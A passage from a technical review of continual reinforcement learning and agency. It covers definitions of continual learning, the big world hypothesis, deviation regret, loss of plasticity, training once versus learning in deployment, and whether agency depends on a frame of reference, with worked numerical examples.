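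Abel and colleagues anticipate the objection that this makes the definition empty, and give two replies. The first is a conjecture that any definition of continual learning will depend on an arbitrarily chosen reference object. This is plausible, since somebody has to decide which changes count as learning and which are just responses to new input. In their 2025 paper on frames of reference, they extend this dependence to adaptivity in general, quoting the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

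A concept can be relative and still be meaningful. Speed is relative, for example, and physicists can convert it from one frame of reference to another. The relation between bases is much weaker than a conversion rule. Adding members to a basis that generates an agent can turn the agent from a continual learner into one that stops learning, but never the reverse, because an agent that settles on a member of the smaller basis also settles on a member of the larger one. The first reply also contains no reason to prefer one basis to another.

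The second reply is that engineers don't choose the basis arbitrarily in practice. Memory and computing power limit which networks they can build, and the training method determines how a program moves from one setting of the weights to another. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a small network with 64 adjustable numbers. The program settles on one setting of these numbers if its step size eventually reaches zero, but keeps searching if a second procedure keeps adjusting the step size without it ever reaching zero. Anyone who knew how this program worked would probably choose the 64 numbers as the basis.

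This reply is much stronger, but it relies on knowing how the agent works inside, and the definition mentions only behaviour. An observer who saw only the sprinkler's output couldn't tell whether the sprinkler contained a clock or a mechanism that kept choosing between two constant policies.

Engineers can also disagree about which basis is natural. For example, a language model may have fixed weights but give answers that depend on a long conversation. If each member of the basis is a setting of the weights, the model has settled, because each setting determines a response to any conversation. If the members are rules that look only at the latest message, the model may keep switching among them. Behdin and colleagues accept that learning from context can in principle count as continual learning, but they leave open whether a finite context is enough.

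They also accept that periodic retraining can count as a learning rule. If the agent decides when to retrain, it is adapting by itself. If its owners decide, whether it is adapting by itself depends on whether they count as part of the agent. The second reply therefore works well for comparing two training methods for the same network, but whether a system learns continually can still depend on which reasonable description of it we choose.

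### What counts as adaptation

The 2023 definition requires an agent to keep changing forever, but not to build on what it has learned, which Ring required. An agent that cycles endlessly through a list of bad policies could therefore count as a continual learning agent. Performance matters only in deciding whether a problem is continual, and even then the definition doesn't specify how the best agents should learn.

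Researchers who use the definition therefore add requirements. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, describe it as broader than the setting they have in mind. Their agent has one uninterrupted life, with no resets and no signals marking the boundaries between tasks, and must work within stated limits on storage and computation. They list ten desirable properties, such as keeping useful abilities while remaining able to learn, and acquiring skills before any reward makes them useful. In their view, an agent could be a continual learner without all ten, and having all ten would not prove that it was one. They know of no published evaluation in which one agent shows all ten.

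Hadi asked Abel at the March 2026 talk to define adaptation. Abel's next slide offered four candidate views. They give different results for the sprinkler and for the Q-learning agent with a constant step size:

| View | What counts as adaptation | Sprinkler | Q-learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | The agent has a special learning mechanism | No | Yes |
| Behaviour | Experience causes a meaningful change in behaviour | No | Yes |
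| Knowledge | The agent becomes less uncertain or gains knowledge | No | Yes, but a switch makes much of it out of date |
| Performance | The agent gets better at a task | No | Yes after a switch, but not indefinitely |

The sprinkler fails even on the behavioural view, although the 2023 definition is itself about behaviour. Its actions depend only on how many steps have passed. The definition allows this because a learning rule may use the whole history but may also ignore every observation in it, so experience does not have to cause the change.

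Hadi suggested another notion, that a system adapts when it comes to reflect the statistics of its environment. For example, vertical and horizontal lines are more common than slanted ones in natural scenes, and the visual cortex has more neurons that respond to them. Another participant, Eli Sennesh, objected that over evolutionary time this becomes a tautology, because organisms that don't fit their environment die, as fish do out of water. Hadi replied that the interesting part is the imprint the environment leaves on the organism's internal model. Abel classed the proposal as a version of the mechanistic view. Gopnik argued that reducing uncertainty can't be all there is to learning, since even three- and four-year-olds sometimes restructure their whole way of understanding something, much as scientists do in a paradigm shift.

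Hadi concluded that adaptation was the least developed part of both the paper and the discussion, which left unclear what an agent adapts to, over what timescale, and whether its behaviour or its internal representations must change. The criticism is fair, even though a formal definition of continual learning had existed since 2023. That definition specifies exactly when an agent stops switching, but whoever chooses the basis still has to answer Hadi's questions. Abel told the group that a later talk on plasticity would define adaptation by how incoming data influence an agent's mind or behaviour.

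## Judging a learner when there is no final solution, since 2024

The 2023 definition of a continual problem gives no reason to expect such problems outside specially built environments. Sutton and the computer scientist Khurram Javed offered one in 2024 with their *big world hypothesis*. It holds that, for many problems, the world is so much larger than the agent that the agent cannot represent the best policy or value function, even with unlimited data. Javed had already presented the idea in a talk hosted by Amii, a Canadian research institute. Amii's summary, *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), reports his main conclusion, that computationally efficient continual learning algorithms are promising in big worlds.

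### Why a small memory can require endless learning

Suppose a delivery robot serves four buildings. Their door codes never change, but the robot can remember only one code at a time and has to phone the porter when it doesn't know the one it needs. Each week a dispatcher picks a building at random and sends the robot there ten times.

If the robot learns one code and keeps it forever, it knows the right code on a quarter of its visits. If it always overwrites its memory with the latest code, it phones only on the first visit of the week, and only if the building has changed since last week. It then averages 0.75 calls per ten visits, so it knows the code 92.5% of the time. A robot with room for four codes could stop learning once it had visited every building.

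Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) make this argument in general terms in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They define the aim of continual learning as maximizing average reward per step with limited computation. By this standard, forgetting information is harmless if the agent will never need it again.

In their example, an agent predicts a sequence of bits. Each bit differs from the previous one with a fixed probability $p$, which is either 0.1 or 0.8 with equal probability. The agent isn't told which. An agent with plenty of memory soon learns the value of $p$, and then predicts 90% or 80% of the bits correctly, or 85% on average. If an agent with one bit of memory uses it to store the latest bit, it has no room for evidence about $p$. Its best prediction is then that the next bit will be the same, which is right 55% of the time on average.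 An agent that instead stores its current guess, and changes it after only half of its mistakes, is right about 61% of the time, so storing the latest bit isn't quite the optimal use of the memory that Kumar and colleagues call it. No one-bit rule reaches 85%, so the shortfall never disappears, even though the environment never changes.

Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, turn this into a definition. Let $X_t$ be the observation at time $t$ and $U_t$ the agent's state, which can hold only a limited amount of information about the past. An environment is *non-stationary with respect to an agent* if

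$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\; \mathbb{I}(X_{t+1};\, X_{t+2:\infty} \mid U_t) > 0.$$

$\mathbb{I}$ is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. The formula means that new observations keep giving the agent information about the future that it doesn't already have. The four buildings are non-stationary with respect to the robot with one memory slot, but the robot's owner could also correctly say that the buildings never change.

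Kumar and colleagues also prove that an agent's prediction error has two parts. *Forgetting* is useful information that the agent drops from its state, and *implasticity* is useful information in a new observation that the agent fails to take in. The robot that overwrites its memory makes errors from forgetting when it returns to an earlier building, while the one that keeps its first code makes errors from implasticity.

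A learner with a small memory doesn't always benefit from learning endlessly. If the dispatcher picked a building at random before every visit, the robot would know the code a quarter of the time whether or not it overwrote its memory. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a policy that stops changing can be optimal in cases like this, where all parts of the history are equally informative about the future, but they reply that such environments do not reflect reality. The argument from limited memory therefore also assumes that recent information is more useful than old information, which is plausible for most environments but not guaranteed by their size.

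They want researchers to build simulated worlds in which the best agent of limited capacity never stops learning and extra capacity always helps. In the simplest case, ten times the capacity would cut the error to a tenth, however large the agent already was. Their candidate for such a world is Rule 110, a row of cells with a simple update rule that can carry out any computation. The agent sees only part of the row and must predict what it will see next. In their test, deeper neural networks made smaller errors, roughly in line with the desired pattern.

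### Four habits from problems that end

If an agent can never reach the best policy, its distance from that policy is a poor measure of how well it is learning. Bowling and Elelimy, with two coauthors, argue that researchers inherited their standard tools from problems that end, and that four of these tools hold back work on continual learning:

| Foundation | Objection | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|---|
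| The problem is an MDP | The usual assumptions let the agent return to earlier situations | The history process |
| Learning should produce a fixed policy or value function | A limited agent has to keep revising its approximation | Behaviour in response to experience |
| The measure is the expected sum of rewards | Nobody can estimate it from a single life | Deviation regret |
| Test environments come in episodes | Restarts make continual learning unnecessary | Environments without restarts or an obvious Markov state |

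The four foundations of traditional reinforcement learning that Bowling and Elelimy question support one another. Someone who wants an optimal policy, for example, needs a Markov decision process (MDP) that has one and episodes in which an agent can find it. Bowling and Elelimy give formal replacements for the MDP and for the expected sum of rewards as the measure of performance. They only discuss how to replace the other two, the focus on optimal policies and the use of episodic benchmarks.

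The first objection is to assumptions that usually come with MDPs, not to the MDP itself. An MDP whose state is the entire history can describe a life that can't be repeated, but that description doesn't help anyone learn.

The third objection is the most important for judging an agent. To estimate a policy's expected reward by experiment, a researcher runs the policy many times from the same starting point and averages the totals. But an agent that runs only once produces only one total. The usual substitute is the average reward per step over a long run, which works if the agent can always get back to where it was. If an early action is irreversible, the average may mostly reflect that action.

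Bowling and Elelimy imagine an agent whose first choice is between left and right, with no information about either. Left leads to endless games of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always plays rock. Right leads to endless games of Go against a strong opponent. An agent that happens to go left will get more reward than an excellent learner that goes right, even if the learner eventually wins most of its games. A single uninformed guess therefore determines how the two rank by expected reward.

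Expected reward is still well defined, and a researcher with a simulator can estimate it by restarting the world as often as necessary. The problem arises when an agent, or its owner, has only one history to go on. Bowling and Elelimy accept that public rankings of agents may still have to use expected reward.

### The history process

Bowling and Elelimy replace the MDP with the general kind of environment, in which each observation may depend on the whole history. They call the resulting interaction a *history process*, in which no situation has to occur twice.

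The agent assigns each history to one of a finite set of its own states, which need not satisfy the Markov property, and its policies choose actions based on these states. The agent basis is the set of available policies, and the learning rule $\sigma$ picks one of them after each history, possibly at random.

Each history also creates a new world. If $h$ has already happened, the agent now faces the environment

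$$e_h(h', a) = e(h \cdot h', a),$$

where $h \cdot h'$ is $h$ followed by $h'$. An agent that burns a bridge lives from then on in a world without the bridge. Bowling and Elelimy want to judge an agent by how well it adapts to the worlds it actually finds itself in.

They keep the reward and assume that the agent's goal satisfies the five axioms of the 2023 theorem, so their criticism of the foundations does not extend to the reward hypothesis. They also use one constant discount, which those axioms do not guarantee.

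### Deviation regret

A *deviation* $\phi$ is a systematic change to the agent's policies, such as "always take the first action" or "double this weight in the network". Deviation regret measures how much better the agent would have done with the change, starting from each of the situations it was actually in. Let $G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+n-1} \gamma^{\,i-t} R_i$ be the discounted reward over the $n$ steps from time $t$. For an agent $\lambda$ with learning rule $\sigma$ in environment $e$, the deviation regret after $T$ steps is

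$$\rho_T(\phi, \lambda, e) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[G_t \mid \phi(\sigma), h_{t-1}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[G_t \mid \sigma, h_{t-1}\big]\Big).$$

The first expectation applies the deviation from time $t$ onwards, and the second leaves the agent unchanged. Both start from the history $h_{t-1}$ that actually occurred. Discounting restarts at each $t$, so late situations count as much as early ones. An agent does well if its regret approaches zero for every deviation in some chosen set.

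Bowling and Elelimy describe an environment with two states, one good and one poor. Staying in the good state gives a reward of 2 per step, and staying in the poor state gives 1. Switching between them carries a penalty of 10. The agent starts in the good state, and the discount factor is 0.5. Staying forever is then worth 4 in the good state and 2 in the poor one.

Suppose an agent stays for one step, switches, and then stays forever. Its return from the second step is $-10 + 0.5 \cdot 2 = -9$, and from the first it is $2 + 0.5 \cdot (-9) = -2.5$. Compare it with the deviation "always stay", using an unlimited horizon:

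| Step | State | Action | Return with the deviation | Agent's return | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | stay | 4 | −2.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | good | switch | 4 | −9 | 13 |
| 3 | poor | stay | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | poor | stay | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The deviation regret after four steps is $19.5/4 \approx 4.9$. After 1,000 steps it is about 0.02, because the agent makes no further mistakes. Policy regret, a more familiar measure, compares the agent with one that never left the good state. By that measure, the agent falls short by 2 at every later step.

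The verdict depends on the discount, because going back from the poor state, which gives a reward of −10, is better than remaining there only if the discount is above 11/12. At 0.95, going back and staying is worth $-10 + 0.95 \cdot 40 = 28$, while remaining in the poor state is worth 20. An agent that remained would keep a deviation regret of 8 per step relative to the plan of going back.

An agent can estimate its own deviation regret from a single history if it keeps acting with some randomness. Suppose it has two actions, one of which is to stay, and chooses each half the time. To estimate what always staying would have earned over three steps, it uses only the stretches in which it stayed all three times. These are one in eight of all stretches, so it counts each one eight times. Bowling and Elelimy prove that such estimates converge to the true regret if the agent always gives every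 action at least a fixed positive probability. (Their printed pseudocode subtracts the two returns in the opposite order from their definition.) The guarantee holds only in the long run, and convergence could take extremely long because, over 20 steps, this agent would act as the deviation requires in only about one stretch in a million.

### What deviation regret leaves out

Deviation regret can't be used to rank agents, because two agents usually end up in different situations, and low regret in an easy situation isn't comparable to low regret in a hard one. Bowling and Elelimy concede this and recommend using it to judge whether a single agent is adapting well. The result also depends on which deviations the researcher includes, much as the 2023 definition depends on the basis.

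Another objection is that an agent could avoid regret by going somewhere that leaves it nothing to learn. Bowling and Elelimy suggest slowly lengthening the horizon $n$, so that the agent incurs regret if there is any way out that would eventually lead to more reward. If there is no way out, they say, the agent is doing the best it can. That is true once the agent is stuck, but it may have got stuck through its own mistake. In the example above, the disastrous switch adds 19.5 to a total that is then divided by an ever larger number of steps, so someone worried about irreversible accidents would need a different measure.

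Rojas and Lee look for a way to account for risk when judging a learner. They point out that a risk score for a fixed period ignores everything after the period ends, while a score for an endless life would require endless memory. They also reject scores built up step by step from later scores, arguing that these don't let new observations change which of two outcomes is riskier. That argument is less convincing, because the usual consistency condition is only that if one outcome is sure to look less risky than another tomorrow, it must look less risky today. Tomorrow's observations can still change the comparison.

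### The swimmer experiment

Bowling and Elelimy tested whether current algorithms can keep learning by modifying Swimmer, a simulated robot that has to propel itself through a fluid. Researchers normally restart the robot at regular intervals, but this version never restarts. They trained it with PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, using the usual settings for such robots. The policy network had two hidden layers of 64 units. They ran the experiment with 10 different random seeds, for 50 million steps each.

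All ten agents improved at first and then failed, some sooner than others. By about 20 million steps, none was still learning successfully.

A falling reward shows that something has gone wrong, but not whether the agent could have done better. To test this, Bowling and Elelimy saved copies of each network during training and used them as deviations. After an agent failed, its best saved copy almost always earned more than the agent did from the same point in the history. The network was therefore large enough to represent a better policy, which the agent had lost.

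This is good evidence that a standard algorithm can fail when trained for a long time, though it comes from one algorithm with one group of settings in one environment. It is weaker evidence for the big world hypothesis, because the simplest remedy on this task would be to stop training early and keep the best network, which is a fixed policy.

### An agent inside a larger computation

In the work on limited memory, the researcher decides how small the agent is. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, object that such limits can be arbitrary, and that limits on information are hard to measure or enforce. They instead make the agent part of its environment, so it is always smaller than the environment, however much it grows. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the AI alignment research institute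 MIRI, had described the basic difficulty that an agent modelling its whole environment in detail would have to include a model of itself as large as itself.

Lewandowski and colleagues use environments like Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. The same rule updates every cell based on the cells around it. The grid can carry out any computation, so some finite region can run an agent. Different cells hold the agent's inputs, outputs, and internal state $\theta$. For an input $x$, the output is $y = \pi(x; \theta)$ and the next internal state is $u(x; \theta)$. This is essentially the structure of the bounded agent.

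If the inputs to a region of the grid are the only route by which the rest of the grid affects its internal state, the region provably behaves exactly like an agent acting in a partially observable MDP. The computation then determines the boundary between agent and environment. The number of cells the agent occupies limits its capacity. For example, an agent with ten black or white cells for its internal state has at most 1,024 internal states.

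No reward comes with this picture, so Lewandowski and colleagues propose an objective that they call *interactivity*. Let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints $x$, and $K(x \mid y)$ the length of the shortest one that does so when given $y$. If $b$ is the record of the agent's inputs and outputs, its interactivity over the next $T$ steps is

$$K(b_{t:t+T-1}) - K(b_{t:t+T-1} \mid b_{0:t-1}).$$

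It is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but its past makes that behaviour predictable. For records of 1,000 bits, the approximate values are:

| Future behaviour | Program length without the past | With the past | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | very short | very short | near 0 |
| Like new coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | near 0 |
| Repeats an earlier random pattern | 1,000 | very short | near 1,000 |

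Lewandowski and colleagues claim that interactivity measures a capability for continually adaptive behaviour. They call this a thesis because it is partly philosophical. The last row of the table is a problem for this thesis, since a machine that repeatedly plays the same long recording scores highly without adapting to anything.

Nobody can compute $K$ in general, so the practical version uses a predictor of the agent's future behaviour. Interactivity is then the total squared error of a frozen copy of the predictor minus that of a copy that keeps learning. If the frozen copy's squared errors over three steps are 1, 4 and 9 and the learning copy's are 1, 1 and 1, the interactivity is 14 − 3 = 11. The recording would no longer score well once the predictor had learned it. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent maximizing interactivity is limited by its capacity and does worse if it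 stops learning. The claim about stopping learning is nearly true by definition, because the two copies make the same errors if neither learns.

In their experiment, the agent observes only its own actions and has to keep producing behaviour that it can learn to predict but can't predict yet. They compared two deep networks for the policy. One used ReLU, a common nonlinear unit that replaces negative numbers with zero. The other was a *deep linear* network, which has several layers but no nonlinear step between them, so it can compute only a linear function. The linear network maintained its interactivity, and its actions followed a slowly changing wave. The ReLU network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. Extra width helped the linear network slightly, and extra depth helped it a lot.

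The result is surprising because nonlinear networks can represent far more. But the agent had no external environment, so the experiment does not show that linear networks would be better at a task such as driving.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

The failures of the swimmer and the ReLU network resemble a wider problem called *loss of plasticity*, in which a deep network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning anything new. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, where a network loses what it knew when it learns something new. Lewandowski and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2024 paper in *Nature*, which found that linear methods avoid loss of plasticity.

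*Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) examines one possible cause. In deep reinforcement learning, the network's last layer typically estimates value as a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers compute. The right weights keep moving, because the training targets depend on the agent's own changing estimates. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the weights $w$ follow

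$$\dot{w} = -2\Sigma w + 2b,$$

where the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the features vary in each direction and $b$ how they relate to the targets.

Suppose for simplicity that $\Sigma$ stays fixed and the best weight in some direction moves at a steady speed $d$. If the features have variance $v$ in that direction, the learned weight eventually trails the best one by $d/(2v)$. This gap is half of $d$ when the variance is 1 and 50 times $d$ when it is 0.01. A network whose features vary in only a few directions can therefore hardly follow changes in the others. The remedy in the paper's title is features that vary equally in every direction.

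The training procedure may also contribute. Behdin and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that Adam and RMSProp, two standard methods for adjusting a network's weights, adapted their step sizes poorly in a simple continual problem. The swimmer's networks used Adam, but nobody has shown that Adam caused their failure.

In *"RL in Big Worlds" Workshop @RLC2026*, Levandowski, D'Eramo and colleagues (2026) announced an August 2026 meeting on agents that see only a small part of their world. They hope this research will one day let systems learn while in use.

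### The case for training once

The strongest evidence for fixed policies is what they have achieved. Besides the backgammon and Go programs, Behdin and colleagues list systems that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, outraced professional players of Gran Turismo, steered balloons in the stratosphere and controlled the plasma in a fusion reactor. In every case the developers trained the policy first and did not change it during use.

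Behdin and colleagues answer that these problems suited the method because the environments were stable or easy to simulate, or the system was in use too briefly for much to change. They limit their claim to what they call *measurable deployment*, in which the agent can't reach an optimal policy but still receives a trustworthy reward after release. A robot vacuum cleaner gets plenty of feedback in a factory test but very little in a home, so their argument may not apply to home use.

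Two commercial systems learn while in use. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day, and its developers release a newly trained version every 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than before, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The ride company Lyft introduced a system in 2021 that updates its estimates as it matches drivers with passengers. It brought in more than \$30 million of extra revenue a year, and drivers completed millions more rides.

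Lyft's system is the better example, because its developers credit the gains to learning during use. The Cursor figures do not separate the effect of frequent updates from the effect of training on users' reactions. Cursor's method is also close to the opposing side's recommendation to retrain a fixed policy whenever it gets out of date.

The main question about retraining is whether it is fast enough and uses little enough computation. Kumar and colleagues' 2023 monograph describes a program that predicts electricity prices and trains a new network from scratch every month on the past year's data. This wastes the computation used to train the previous network, and the program can never learn a skill that requires more than a year of data. An engineer could fix both faults by starting from the old network and keeping more data, without letting the program update itself between releases.

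Behdin and colleagues compare the two approaches on the task of swinging a pendulum upright. One agent learned throughout a single run of 250,000 steps. The other used a copy of the first agent's policy, which was replaced every 30,000 steps and fixed in between. On an ordinary pendulum, the copies eventually did as well as the learner. When simulated rust made the joint steadily stiffer, the copies fell behind, and the same happened across 30 runs. The experiment shows that retraining fails if the world changes faster than the updates arrive. Copying the policy more often should narrow the gap, and Behdin and colleagues say that tuning the learning rate might too.

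Systems that learn in use are harder to test. Engineers can examine a fixed policy thoroughly before release and list the ways it fails, but their results may no longer hold once the policy changes. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy isn't safe either, because its performance worsens as the world changes, and that learning systems could adapt to new safety rules. Their argument shows that a fixed policy needs monitoring and replacement, but not that a system which changes itself is safer than one whose changes engineers test first.

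Lyft's developers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". They tested theirs by repeatedly switching between policies in live use before releasing it worldwide. Behdin and colleagues recommend similar tests, continuous monitoring, and a fixed policy to fall back on if the learner behaves unexpectedly.

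## The 2025 argument that agency depends on a frame of reference

A rock has an agent function as soon as somebody decides what its inputs and outputs are, so a test for agency has to require more than such a function. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues start from a definition that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde published in 2009. The original has three conditions, which *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) lists as individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. Abel and colleagues split the last one in two, so that a system must

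- have a *boundary* that separates it from its surroundings,
- be the *source of its own actions*,
- have a *goal* that regulates what it does,
- *adapt* its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal.

A system has agency exactly when it meets all four conditions. Abel and colleagues argue that nobody can check these conditions without first making four choices that the system itself doesn't determine. They call this set of choices a *reference frame* and conclude that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to one.

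### Where the agent ends

The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick, which can count as part of the person holding it or not, depending on what the person is doing with it. Abel and colleagues take a more technical example from Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019). Programs that play arcade games usually shrink each screen image before a neural network evaluates the possible actions. The shrinking can count as the last step of the environment or the first step of the agent. The program does the same thing either way, but the optimal policy may differ.

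Suppose a robot chooses one of two rooms and then guesses whether a coin lying on a table there shows heads or tails. The coin shows heads 90% of the time in the first room and 60% of the time in the second. The robot's camera sees the coin, but a processing step blurs the image. If the blurring belongs to the agent, the environment supplies a sharp image, so the optimal policy is to read the coin, which gives the right answer every time in either room. If the blurring belongs to the environment, the optimal policy is to choose the first room and guess heads, which is right 90% of the time. Jiang uses a similar construction to show that an expert who sees more than a learner can be a useless teacher. In this example, an expert who can read the coin has no reason to prefer the first room.

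The choice of description can also change theoretical guarantees. In Jiang's smallest example, the agent has a single action, which earns 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so its average reward is 0.5 under either description. Its model always predicts 0.5. One description has two situations, one that always gives 1 and one that always gives 0. The model's mean squared error is then 0.25, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of only $0.5 - 2\sqrt{0.25} = -0.5$. The other description has one situation with a random reward, so the model's prediction equals the average reward and the theorem guarantees 0.5.

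Jiang lists the value functions, the optimal policy and its value, and the errors in the Bellman equation as quantities that depend on the boundary. The expected return of a fixed policy does not, because anyone can estimate it by running the policy, without saying where the agent ends. (The Proposition 10 that Abel and colleagues cite for this dependence is about something else in the 2019 text, namely whether data can verify a common assumption. The list comes in a separate discussion.)

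This is weaker support than it first appears. None of these quantities determines whether something is an agent, and Jiang's main result is an analysis whose assumptions and guarantees stay the same wherever the boundary is drawn. Abel and colleagues also acknowledge that the boundary may differ in kind from the other conditions, because choosing it means choosing which system to discuss. A person and a person with a stick may differ in whether they count as agents, but they also differ in weight, and nobody concludes from this that weight depends on a frame of reference. Abel and colleagues reply that their argument rests on all four conditions, not this one alone.

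### Detecting an agent by experiment

A bird that flaps its wings is the source of its own movement, while a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not. To make this distinction precise, Abel and colleagues rely on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. But a firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost.

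The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse therefore finds the cheese with probability $0.75 \cdot 0.9 + 0.25 \cdot 0.1 = 0.7$ if it chooses right, and with probability 0.3 if it chooses left.

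An ordinary causal model of this has three variables: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism variable* for each one, which represents the rule that sets it. These are the mouse's decision rule, the chance of slipping and the odds on where the cheese is. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, gives the mouse a chance to learn about the change, and watches its decision rule:

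| Change | Chance of cheese, going right | Chance of cheese, going left | Mouse's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
| Cheese on the right with probability 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| Mouse slips with probability 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |

The mouse responds to both changes, so the experimenter needs further tests to find out what it wants. In the first test, the cheese arrives at random, regardless of the mouse's position. The mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. No such test can show that the cheese is merely a means, because it is the last variable in the chain, so the procedure labels it the goal. In the second test, the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. The mouse then has no reason to respond to the cheese's location. Its earlier responses therefore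 depended on the effects of its choice, and the procedure labels that choice a decision.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram of decisions and goals under five assumptions. Some are demanding. For example, every agent must respond optimally to every change, and the experimenter must be able to replace a mechanism with any deterministic rule. The theorem also assumes that only decisions respond in the way being tested for, so it doesn't show that the procedure could identify a convincing imitation.

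An installed thermostat fails the test because, if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on when the room got cold. But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They also count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

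The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its reading is correct:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | The right thermometer |

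Each row suits a different purpose, but every row contains an agent, whereas Abel and colleagues claim that an agent can appear under one plausible choice of variables and not under another. Kenton and colleagues say only that the level of detail may affect whether the procedure discovers an agent. A model that included the mouse's choice but none of its effects would certainly show no agent, because the tests need an effect. This looks more like a failure to detect an agent than evidence that the mouse isn't one.

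Some of the dependence may also come from this particular method. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the algorithm finds an agent in the mouse example only if the model includes mechanism variables, although the models with and without them are essentially the same. The paper proposes a definition that needs only an ordinary causal model and gives a score instead of a yes or no.

### Goals that fit everything

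Take any system with inputs and outputs, and suppose that its reward is zero at every step. Every policy then has the value

$$v^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \cdot 0\right] = 0,$$

so every policy is optimal, including whatever the system actually does. Abel and colleagues take this result from early work on inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour, by Stuart Russell in 1998 and by Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000. Other goals are just as cheap. A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees can have the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, and a rock can have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

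The zero reward fits every behaviour, whether a thermostat heats in winter, heats in July or switches at random. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) find the same problem in causal models, where any variable counts as a rational agent if its utility is constant. They therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one whose decision rule differs between at least two contexts. This excludes the rock and the installed thermostat but not empty goals, because a variable that changes its rule for no reason still maximizes a constant utility.

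Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour usually add a principle for choosing among the candidate rewards. For instance, they may prefer simple rewards or assume that behaviour is as random as the evidence allows. Abel and colleagues count such a principle as part of the frame of reference, because the behaviour alone doesn't determine which principle to use.

The 2025 argument is right that behaviour alone can't identify a goal, but this doesn't make goals relative. Infinitely many curves pass through any ten observations of a planet, and astronomers need a principle to choose one, yet the planet has a definite orbit. Similarly, a Q-learning program has a definite reward function, which an engineer can read in the code. A reward function that is always zero also fits everything the program does, but it isn't what the program was learning to maximize. The argument that goals are relative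 is much stronger for a thermostat or a bacterium, because neither contains a reward function written in code.

### What a system adapts to

Zadeh held that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so for him the important question was what it is adaptive to. A thermostat adapts to a cold night but not to a new kind of heater. Abel and colleagues give the example of a policy that maps each state to an action. The policy adapts all the time if any change in output counts as adaptation, but never if adaptation requires it to respond differently to the same state. As with the agent basis, whether the policy adapts depends on which behaviours count as fixed.

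Zadeh's remark supports a weaker conclusion than frame-dependence. "Is the thermostat adaptive?" can't be answered until someone specifies what it adapts to, just as "Is Anna taller?" can't be answered until someone specifies whom she is being compared with. Once the question is complete, everyone should give the same answer.

### One thermostat, two verdicts

Abel and colleagues sketch two frames for a thermostat without working through the verdicts. Here are two complete ones, for a person who repairs thermostats and a person who designs them. Both draw the boundary around the plastic case, so they are judging the same object:

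| Condition | Repairer's standard | Met? | Designer's standard | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The case | Yes | The case | Yes |
| Source of action | Switching must change if the heater changes after installation | No | Switching must change if the heater changes before the design stage | Yes |
| Goal | The goal must predict something that the wiring diagram does not | No | The goal must describe the behaviour more briefly than a list of responses | Yes |
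| Adaptation | The rule linking readings to switching must change | No | The output must change with the readings | Yes |

The repairer concludes that the thermostat is not an agent and the designer concludes that it is, although they agree about its wiring, its design history and what it will do tonight.

The designer's second entry is the most doubtful. Like the second row of the thermometer table, the designer's model leaves out the blueprint and credits the device with its designers' ability to respond. A critic could say that the designer has moved the boundary to include the design process. The four choices in a frame are therefore less independent than they look, and a precise theory would have to specify which combinations are allowed.

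### From many systems to any measurement

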